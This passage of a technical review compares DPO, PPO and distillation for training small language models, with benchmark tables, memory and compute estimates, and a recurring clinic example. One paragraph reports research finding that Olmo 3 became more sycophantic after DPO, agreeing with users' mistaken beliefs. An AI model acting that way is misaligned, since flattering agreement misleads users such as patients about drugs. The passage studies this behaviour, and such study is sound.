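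In the first test, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier serving as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to turn them into six preference pairs per opening. They then made 22 training runs with several methods and settings, measuring average reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. Errors in a learned reward model could not explain that version's shortfall, so it must have come from the optimisation.

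The second test was summarising Reddit posts, using people's comparisons of summaries. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. DPO's performance also dropped less when the sampling was more random.

The four-point gap is not very convincing, because GPT-4's judgments depended on the prompt. In direct comparisons, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time with a prompt that asked for concision, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt. The researchers noticed that, with the simpler prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

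The same models also summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. This is some evidence against the argument that RLHF generalises better because it can use unlabelled prompts, since only PPO had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts.

For the third test, the researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on 170,000 conversations between people and an assistant. They had no working PPO model for comparison, because the public one they tried did no better than the base Pythia model. As a substitute, they sampled 128 answers from an SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this method with a tiny fraction of the computation per question. It was also the only method requiring little computation whose answers beat the dataset's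 preferred answers, according to GPT-4.

These experiments showed that DPO could work on small models with almost no tuning. They did not measure factual accuracy or refusals, and PPO may have been poorly tuned. Xu and colleagues later worked out which settings PPO needed and got better results from it than from DPO.

### Why developers of small models adopted it

DPO was the first preference method without reinforcement learning to become widely used in open models. *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's 2025 account of building the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, attributes this to DPO's simple code, stability and good results with modest amounts of data. It describes DPO as the default way to improve an SFT model before trying anything more complex.

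Short DPO runs also make mistakes easier to correct, because a team can repeat a run with different settings. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with DPO on 16 data-centre GPUs, and each run took one to four hours.

The SmolLM3 team did so, choosing APO-zero after comparing several relatives of DPO. Its loss separately pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. APO-zero raised the model's score on IFEval, a test of obeying checkable instructions such as word limits, by 15 to 20 percentage points over SFT. The final run used 169,000 pairs, although much smaller sets also improved on the SFT model. The team skipped reinforcement learning, mainly because it lacked time, but also because the model was already the best of its size.

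The team also tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.99. A value of 0.1 worked best, and lower values left the model worse than it had been after SFT. Hugging Face says this is because a low β keeps the policy close to the reference model, but the formula for π* implies the opposite. More likely, the policy did worse because it had too much freedom to move away from the reference model. *Cultivating Pluralism* reports a similar problem with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. At β = 0.05, one version started counting or repeating itself at the end of its answers, and the researchers had to raise β to 0.2. DPO therefore needs some tuning, even if less than PPO.

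Microsoft used DPO as one of several stages in training Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. After learning to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, Phi-4-mini solved 43.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A round of DPO raised this to 50.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.5%.

Some developers of small models get much of their improvement from distillation, which means training on the outputs of a larger model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) attributes the strong knowledge scores of the small Qwen 3 models mainly to distillation.

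### Variants of the loss

DPO's simplicity also makes it easy to modify. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, and pushes the implicit rewards of good answers above a baseline and those of bad answers below it. A clinic could use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that patients leave. ORPO drops the reference model and adds a penalty to the SFT loss when the rejected answer is too likely relative to the chosen one, so SFT and preference training happen together. SimPO also drops the reference model. Its reward is the answer's average log-probability per token, and its loss pushes the chosen answer's reward above the rejected answer's by a set margin. Dropping the reference model saves memory but also removes the term that explicitly limits how far the policy can drift.

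Switching between several of these losses takes one line of code in Hugging Face's training library, but the settings don't always carry over. In experiments based on the recipe for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, *GAW-PO* (2026) found that the model learned nothing from SimPO at the learning rate in SimPO's official code, so the rate had to be doubled. For KTO, the paper used half its DPO learning rate because higher values made training worse.

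Length normalisation is another change to DPO that has become part of a major recipe. Standard DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so a long answer can build up a large implicit reward from tiny changes in each token's probability. Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. This requires a much larger β, typically 5, which for two answers of 50 tokens each is equivalent to β = 0.1 in the standard loss. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared standard DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only the last improved on the starting model overall. This result weakens the claim that the original loss works well without adjustment.

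### DPO in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is the most useful recent release for judging DPO, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and model at every stage. The 7-billion-parameter version comes as an Instruct model, which answers directly, and a Think model, which reasons at length first. Both went through SFT, then length-normalised DPO, then reinforcement learning.

| Test | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: final |
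|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, LLM judge) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

DPO had its largest effect on chat quality, as scored by an LLM judge, with the Instruct model's score nearly doubling. PopQA scores rose by about four points in both models. Repeated evaluations of the same model typically differ by only about 0.2 points on this test, so the rise is not measurement noise. It may still overstate the gain in accuracy, because answers are marked correct if they contain the right name, and a wordier model has more chances to include it. Reinforcement learning then cut the Instruct model's PopQA score to below its level before DPO. Safety scores barely changed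 during DPO in the Instruct model and rose by about two points in the Think model.

The developers also tested whether they needed DPO. For the Think model, they took the chosen answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the rejected answers from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, a method from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). More SFT on the chosen answers reduced the average score on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same answers, paired with the rejected ones, raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the chosen answers were no better than what the model had already learned to imitate, so it could learn only from the contrast with worse answers. This is a strong argument for preference training over more SFT, but a weaker one for DPO over RLHF, because a reward model could learn from the same contrast.

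In another test, they varied the stages after SFT and averaged the same ten scores.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO alone did slightly better than reinforcement learning alone, and the combination did best. Each figure comes from a single evaluation, so the 0.8 gap between the middle two rows means little. The reinforcement learning also differed from standard RLHF. It used a version of GRPO without a KL penalty, and its rewards came from programs that checked mathematics, code and instruction following, and from an LLM judge for general chat, rather than from a reward model trained on preference pairs. Olmo 3 therefore shows that DPO is a valuable training stage for a current 7-billion-parameter model, but not that it beats RLHF.

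The release also shows that DPO can introduce unwanted behavior unnoticed. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically after its DPO stage, and reinforcement learning did not undo this. The increase was smaller when the researchers trained only on pairs judged by a GPT model than when they trained only on the strong-versus-weak pairs. An assistant that agrees with a patient's mistaken belief about a drug is dangerous even if its PopQA score has improved.

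### The reply about old data

The main practical objection to DPO is that it learns from answers written before training, often by other models. Its defenders reply that the loss doesn't require this. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both answers in each pair from the SFT model itself, then asking people to compare them. The pairs then show mistakes that model makes, at least at the start of training. Developers can reuse a public dataset to avoid collecting new pairs. If the model that wrote the dataset's answers isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen answers, so that the reference model is closer to the data.

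Iterative DPO extends this by collecting new pairs as the model changes. Hugging Face describes how Snorkel AI, a data company, split the prompts of a preference dataset into three parts. In each round, the current model writes several answers to every prompt in one part, a grader decides which are better, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The improved model then writes the answers for the next round.

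A clinic that did the same with its 50,000 past questions would need a grader, as it would for RLHF, but it could generate the answers, grade them and train the model at different times on the same graphics card. Staff could also read a sample of the pairs before training, whereas in PPO the reward model's scores go straight into the next update.

DPO also uses only the order of the grader's scores. If a reward model wrongly gives an evasive answer a score of 10 when the alternative gets 2, DPO treats the pair as if the scores had been 3 and 2, whereas PPO would optimize for the higher score. The drawback is that an answer rejected for a lethal dose counts the same in DPO's loss as one rejected for a clumsy sentence.

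Fresh preference pairs still go out of date within each round, whereas PPO generates new answers for every batch. How much this matters depends on how quickly the model changes and how many rounds the developer can run. Hugging Face's engineers accept that a fixed set of pairs eventually stops being useful, and they recommend reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

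## The case that data matter more than the algorithm

Supporters of RLHF and DPO mostly disagree about how to use a given set of preference pairs. Other researchers think a developer with one graphics card will gain more by choosing better pairs, or by copying a stronger model, than by replacing DPO with PPO.

### Fourteen datasets under DPO

The main evidence for this view comes from Ivison and colleagues. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model built on Llama 2, and used DPO to train a separate copy on each of 14 preference datasets (UltraFeedback counts twice because it was labelled in two ways). They then ran 11 tests and grouped the scores into six categories. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The table gives some of the results.

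| Preference data | Who judged the answers | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteers on a chatbot site | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers on a chatbot site | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| StackExchange | Web users' votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
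| HelpSteer | Human annotators | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | Language models | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, aspect by aspect | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Every row used the same algorithm, yet the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Knowledge, as measured by MMLU, barely changed. Truthfulness here means the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative.

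Safety scores have the widest range. They combine a test of toxic text with XSTest, which penalises a model both for answering harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones. The two Chatbot Arena datasets cut the safety score by 24 and 34 points, and the researchers suspect that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The same datasets raised the score for following instructions by more than six points, so a developer who checked only chat quality would have considered them a success.

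More pairs did not reliably help. HelpSteer did as well on average as HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth as many pairs. Both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback have separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, which the researchers averaged to decide which answer was better. When they used UltraFeedback's single overall rating instead, the average score was 60.3, a difference of 0.7 points from changing the labels alone.

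They also divided UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that had written the answers. Training on 10,000 pairs from each group gave averages of 57.3 for the strongest models, 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weakest. The judgements therefore seem to matter more than the quality of the answers. Quantity mattered too, since none of these subsets came close to the 61.0 from the full dataset. The effect of quantity was even clearer with StackExchange, where all 500,000 pairs raised truthfulness to 67.4 but a random sample of 60,908 left it at 56.2, slightly below its starting score.

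### The same pairs under PPO and DPO

Ivison and colleagues then compared PPO and DPO on five of the datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and used the same prompts for PPO. The next table shows PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Preference data | Truthfulness | Safety | Coding | Reasoning | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
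| StackExchange | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | −2.0 | −0.6 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | −8.0 | −0.7 | +6.6 | +5.4 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.8 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Mean | −2.5 | +2.3 | +2.9 | +1.3 | +0.7 |

PPO outscored DPO by 0.7 points on average. Switching from the worst of the five datasets to the best raised scores by 6.3 points with either algorithm.

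The mean differences between PPO and DPO in safety and truthfulness each come mostly from one dataset. PPO's 2.3-point advantage on safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points worse on average. Even with Chatbot Arena, PPO left the model 12 points less safe than before preference training, so it only limited damage that a different dataset would have avoided. Most of PPO's 2.5-point deficit on truthfulness comes from Nectar, where it scored 60.1 and DPO scored 68.1. Without Nectar, the deficit is 1.1 points, and with UltraFeedback, the best dataset, PPO was more truthful than DPO. Only PPO's advantage in coding appears with all five datasets.

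Changing the details of the DPO loss seems to matter even less. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested 20 versions of DPO, including the original, on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, training each version five times on school word problems. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found no variant significantly better than the original, which solved about 50% of the problems. One variant, SimPO, was significantly worse, at 38%. The best, ORPO, reached 54%, but with only five runs per version, the test could easily have missed a real improvement of that size.

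### Learning from pairs of weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that preference pairs can help a model even when both answers are worse than what it would write itself, as long as one is better than the other. As in the Olmo 3 tests, SFT on the chosen answers alone can make the model worse, but training on the difference between the two answers can teach it to write better answers than either.

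A toy experiment shows the effect. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 put an average of 5.9 bold headings in each answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced it to 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it. The model had learned to add headings without learning to stop at three. This effect is a risk as well as a benefit, because a slight excess of hedging in a clinic's chosen answers could grow in the same way.

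The researchers then tried the idea on Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter SFT model. Its original preference data consisted of answers from much larger models, judged by GPT-4o at a cost of about $10,000. They replaced this data with pairs in which the chosen answer came from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the rejected answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with no judge. The average over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. TruthfulQA rose from 46.8 to 57.7, and PopQA, the test of short factual questions, from 29.6 to 31.7. The 3-billion-parameter model scores only 15.7 on PopQA, so Tülu 3 is unlikely to owe its PopQA gain to copying that model's facts.

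The rule that the larger model's answer is better is crude, but GPT-4o's labels matched it on 80.5% of the pairs. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o left the average score about the same, at 62.9, but raised the TruthfulQA score to 62.4, so careful labelling still helped with truthfulness.

The paper also proves a simple version of the hypothesis. Think of the true rule for sorting items into two classes as a direction in a space with many dimensions, and of each model as another direction. A model's accuracy depends only on its angle to the truth. Suppose the cosine of that angle is 0.5 for the student, 0.3 for the better teacher and 0.1 for the worse one, which means that they are right 67%, 60% and 53% of the time. Training pushes the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. With α for the cosines, the student can improve if

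(α_better − α_worse) · (1 − α_student²) > α_student · overlap,

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. The left side here is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero and the student improves, even though it was already better than both teachers.

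Errors that both teachers share cancel out. The risk is that the better teacher makes more of the student's mistakes than the worse teacher does. That could have happened in 2021, when larger models repeated more popular misconceptions than smaller ones. It is less likely with the models used here, since TruthfulQA scores rise with size in both the small Qwen2.5 and small Llama 3.2 models.

Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, the method's benefit grew with the difference in quality until that difference reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Training Tülu 3 to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, an effect called likelihood displacement. The researchers suggest that this does more harm when even the rejected answers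 are much better than the model's own, because DPO then teaches the model to avoid good answers.

### Who writes the answers matters for safety

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that preference pairs with a clear gap in quality do not always work for safety training, although delta learning might suggest that any such pair will do. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using the same 10,000 safety prompts but changing where the answers came from. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the models' replies for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a false acceptance.

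| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's human-chosen answer | Model's own | 64% | 68% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56% | 66% |
| Larger open model's | Model's own | 50% | 68% |
| Dataset's original pair, labelled by people | Dataset's original pair | 27% | 41% |
| Model's own, scored highest by a reward model | Model's own, scored lowest | 16% | 29% |

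A rate of 27% measured on only 100 requests has a margin of error of about nine points, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. But the last method gave the lowest rate for all six models.

The likely reason is that a model can tell GPT-4o's answers from its own without considering safety. A simple linear classifier separated the two almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within a few steps, apparently because the model had learned to recognise which model wrote each answer. When both answers came from the model itself, the classifier separated them less accurately and the loss fell slowly. Wang and colleagues tried matching the answers' lengths, cleaning up their formatting and matching their relevance to the prompt, but none of these made much difference, so the exact cues remain unknown.

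The recipe that worked best for safety did not produce the most truthful model. When the researchers built pairs from general prompts instead, average scores on five standard tests barely depended on where the answers came from, but TruthfulQA scores did. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral v0.3 scored 50% on TruthfulQA when GPT-4o's answers were used as the chosen ones and 39% when its own were. Part of that difference may be style, since TruthfulQA heavily rewards certain surface features. Mistral also scored lower on MMLU with the GPT-4o pairs (37% compared with 43%). A clinic that wants both safety and truthfulness may need different sources for its safety pairs and its general pairs.

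### Pairs that are too hard for a small model

The right data also depend on the size of the model. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of 2 to 9 billion parameters many times on different samples of preference data. The models consistently learned to rank some test pairs early in training and others late, which suggests that some pairs are inherently harder. To find the hard pairs with less computation, the researchers split the data in half, trained on one half and measured the DPO loss on the other.

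Gao and colleagues found that leaving out the hardest 40–50% of preference pairs improved chat quality for all four models they tested. The best share of pairs to keep rose with model size, from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the hard pairs did not help, which suggests that the pairs were not simply mislabelled. The researchers conclude that these pairs need distinctions that a small model cannot yet make.

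Two fluent answers that differ only in the dose of a drug are probably a hard pair, so this filter could remove the examples a clinic most needs the model to learn from. The researchers measured how often a reward model or an LLM judge preferred the new answers, which is weak evidence of whether the filtered model would get doses right. A developer who filters this way should check which pairs the filter removes.

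### Whether small models pay an alignment tax

Preference training can also reduce a model's general ability, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. In 2022, there was good evidence that this loss was greater in small models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. RLHF lowered the smaller models' average score on tests of knowledge and common sense. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and the same when it contained some. RLHF also improved TruthfulQA scores more in larger models.

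Bai and colleagues noted that their data may have suited the largest model best, because people had given feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models. Their multiple-choice format also tended to lower small models' scores. The alignment tax on small models may therefore have come as much from the data and the test as from model size.

The claim has not held up as a rule about size. In Li's experiments on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, no training method changed the average score on three general tests by more than 0.3 points. DPO on pairs of weak answers raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2's average score on eight tests from 57.8 to 59.0. These studies did not measure general ability in models below 1 billion parameters, so the old result might still apply to them.

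Some models above that size still lose general ability after alignment. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two models on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs. The average score on five general tests fell by 5.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from 76.9 to 71.4, but by only 1.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The two models are nearly the same size and were trained on the same preference data, so something else about them must explain the gap.

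Kim and colleagues found that the most harmful pairs were those where the starting model already strongly favoured one of the two answers. If it favoured the chosen answer, training on the pair changed the weights without teaching it much. If it favoured the rejected one, reversing the preference took large changes. Training Llama only on the fifth of pairs where the starting preference was strongest lowered its general ability by 3.5 points, compared with 0.1 points for the fifth where it was weakest. Pairs whose answers differed greatly in length were also harmful.

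Selecting the best 5% of pairs by these and one other criterion cut Llama's loss of general ability from 5.4 points with the full dataset to 0.9. But a random 5% cut it to 1.1, so most of the reduction came from using fewer pairs. Selection made more difference to what the model learned. On unseen pairs, its accuracy at giving the chosen answer the higher probability rose by 10.8 points with the selected pairs and by 7.0 with the random ones. Choosing the easiest pairs, as Gao and colleagues recommend, left the loss of general ability at 5.4 points.

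### Copying a stronger model

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used distillation to train its smaller models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in two steps. First, the small model learns to imitate answers written by larger models, as in SFT. Then, in on-policy distillation, it writes its own answers, and training reduces the KL divergence between its probabilities for the next token and those of a larger teacher model at each point in the answer.

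The teacher model's probabilities for each token give the small model much more information than RLHF's single score for a whole answer. If the small model writes a wrong dose, a teacher that has learned the right one gives the wrong number a low probability and the right number a high one at that point in the answer.

The team compared this with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model after the first step.

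| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the computing time. It also widened the range of problems the model could solve. Given 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model solved 93.3% of them after distillation, up from 90.0%, while reinforcement learning left the share at 90.0%.

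However, the largest Qwen3 models had been trained with reinforcement learning, so distillation passed on the results of that training rather than replacing it. The comparison also used only mathematics and programming questions, so it did not test whether distillation makes a model more truthful or better at refusing harmful requests.

Later work supports the result but shows that it can vary with the distillation method and the teacher. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the team used the same two steps for the small models in its next series, which also handles images. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a new variant of on-policy distillation raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 10 to more than 41 on AIME 2024 within 150 updates, while GRPO reached about 25. But when a 0.6-billion-parameter model learned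 logic puzzles by ordinary on-policy distillation, its performance collapsed midway through training and only partly recovered. In *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from raw text, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher could produce a better student than an 8-billion-parameter one.

Distillation also needs a suitable teacher. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, so in practice the developer has to run a large open model alongside the student. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) argues that this hidden cost makes plain reinforcement learning attractive, and reports training a small mathematics model that way on a single eight-GPU server for about $26,000. This approach only works where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. A clinic may have neither such a program nor a teacher it trusts on drug doses.

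Learning from preferences sometimes works better than imitation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that learning from rankings worked much better than imitation and often gained more from larger models. Li's results fit the finding about model size. SFT beat DPO on word problems by 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 4 at 3 billion, but lost by 7 at 7 billion. However, the data also differed, because SFT used the dataset's correct solutions and DPO used pairs of the model's own attempts. The largest model already solved 76% of the problems, so it probably had little left to learn by copying those solutions.

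### What the algorithm still adds

Supporters of RLHF can accept most of this evidence and still choose PPO. It had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets Ivison and colleagues tested, and the overall difference was statistically significant. Comparing the gap between two algorithms with the gap between the best and worst datasets is also a little unfair, because few people building a safe assistant would choose the Chatbot Arena votes after seeing the safety scores. For a developer who already has UltraFeedback, PPO adds 1.2 points.

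PPO can also use a separate reward model and extra prompts, which DPO cannot. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because arithmetic improved. When the researchers also took PPO's prompts from the training set of the word-problem test, the model solved 62% of the test problems, up from 46% before preference training. However, adding more mathematics and programming prompts to the general mix did not raise the average. Training the reward model on four times as many preference pairs from mixed sources did not raise it either, although the reward model's own score on a reward-model benchmark rose from 61.0 to 79.8.

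The researchers repeated the comparison on a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They write that DPO did better than PPO, but in their results PPO did better, averaging 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 64.1 for DPO. PPO also failed more easily. With the wider mix of prompts, its average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

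Li found a much larger advantage for reinforcement learning in a narrower setting. Models with 1.5 billion parameters solved 58% of the word problems when trained with a version of GRPO and 49% when trained with DPO. But on harder competition mathematics, the five methods Li compared scored within 0.6 points of one another.

The safety results of Wang and colleagues also lend some support to RLHF. The best pairs in that study were the model's own answers, ranked by a reward model. Some of the benefit attributed to better data may therefore come from training the model on its own answers, which is one of the main arguments for RLHF.

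## Memory, computing time and labelling costs

Training a model on its own answers seems to help with safety, but generating those answers takes computing time. RLHF also keeps more networks in memory than DPO. On a single graphics card, these requirements can determine the choice of method, regardless of which one works better.

### Memory for a 3-billion-parameter model

Trained parameters take far more memory than frozen ones. In the usual mixed-precision set-up, each trained parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages that the Adam optimiser uses to scale its updates. That makes 16 bytes, whereas a frozen parameter needs only its 2-byte weight. A network with 3 billion parameters therefore takes 48 gigabytes to train and 6 to keep frozen.

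The table adds up the memory needed for each method's networks, assuming the value model and the reward model are as large as the policy. It leaves out activations, the intermediate results stored during training, because they depend on the batch size and the length of the answers. The last column assumes LoRA adapters with 1% as many parameters as the network they modify.

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Full training | With LoRA |
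|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | – | 48 GB | 6.5 GB |
| DPO, reference probabilities precomputed | Policy | – | 48 GB | 6.5 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 54 GB | 6.5 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward model | 60 GB | 12.5 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference, reward model | 108 GB | 19 GB |

PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, and the value model accounts for 48 of the extra 54 gigabytes. GRPO, which has no value model, needs only 6 gigabytes more than DPO. On an 80-gigabyte card, DPO and GRPO leave some room for activations, but PPO doesn't fit. Not counting activations, the largest policy that fits on such a card has about 4.4 billion parameters with DPO, 4 billion with GRPO and 2.2 billion with PPO.

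Precomputing the reference probabilities saves DPO another 6 gigabytes. PPO and GRPO can't do this before training starts, because the answers don't exist yet.

LoRA narrows the memory gap between PPO and DPO much more, from 54 gigabytes to 12.5. Training the 30-million-parameter adapter takes about 0.5 gigabytes, on top of 6 for the frozen weights. No method needs a separate reference model, because switching the adapter off restores the original policy. If the policy, value model and reward model are all adapters on one frozen base, PPO needs about 7 gigabytes in total.

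The same arithmetic supports using a large reward model with a small policy. Training a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 50 gigabytes of memory, if the value model is the same size as the policy. The developer would first have to train that reward model, which takes 128 gigabytes with full fine-tuning or about 17 with LoRA.

Real runs can use far more than these minimums. In *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO training of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 peaked at about 89 gigabytes on each of eight H200 cards, or over 700 gigabytes in total. The arithmetic above gives a minimum of about 140 gigabytes, even with a reward model. Activations and the cache used for generation probably explain much of the difference, along with software that reserves spare memory simply because it is available. Reinforcement learning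 can also run on a single card. The GRPO runs in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) each used one 141-gigabyte H200, with no KL penalty and only 16 answers per step.

### Why generating answers takes so long

A graphics card can process all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel. Writing a new answer is slower because each token depends on the ones before it, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes through the model. Each pass also reads the model's weights from memory. For a 3-billion-parameter model, reading these 6 gigabytes takes about 2 milliseconds on a card that reads 3 terabytes a second. The answer therefore takes at least a second, however fast the card can calculate. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on generation speed.

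Generating many answers at once saves time because they share each reading of the weights, but the whole batch has to wait for the slowest answer. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that in one batch from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, half of the answers were ready within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. Each update changes the policy, which then has to generate new answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that SFT avoids this repeated generation because its examples are fixed. Standard DPO avoids it for the same reason.

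Generation usually takes more than half of the training time. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports a share of over 68% for RLHF with all four networks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, *SRT* (2026) measured an average of 65% across four reinforcement learning algorithms, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found at least 50% on four A40 cards. *EfficientRollout* reports 58–71% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Most of these measurements come from reasoning tasks, where answers tend to be long, so the share could be lower for a clinic's short replies.

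If generation takes 65% of the time in a reinforcement learning run, removing it makes the run about 2.9 times as fast. So when reinforcement learning takes ten times as much computing time as DPO, something else must also differ, usually the number of answers processed.

### DPO compared with SFT

DPO needs fewer resources than RLHF but more than SFT. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) timed SFT and DPO on one A100 data-centre GPU, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) estimated the time for full training runs with LoRA on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their models had to find the clauses on which two texts agree, conflict or have nothing in common.

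| Task | SFT | DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying medical passages, 1,000 steps, one A100 | 20 minutes | 50 minutes | 2.5 |
| Summarising discharge notes, 1,000 steps, one A100 | 50 minutes | 160 minutes | 3.2 |
| Extracting clauses, three passes through the data, one H100 | 11.0 hours | 32.6 hours | 3.0 |

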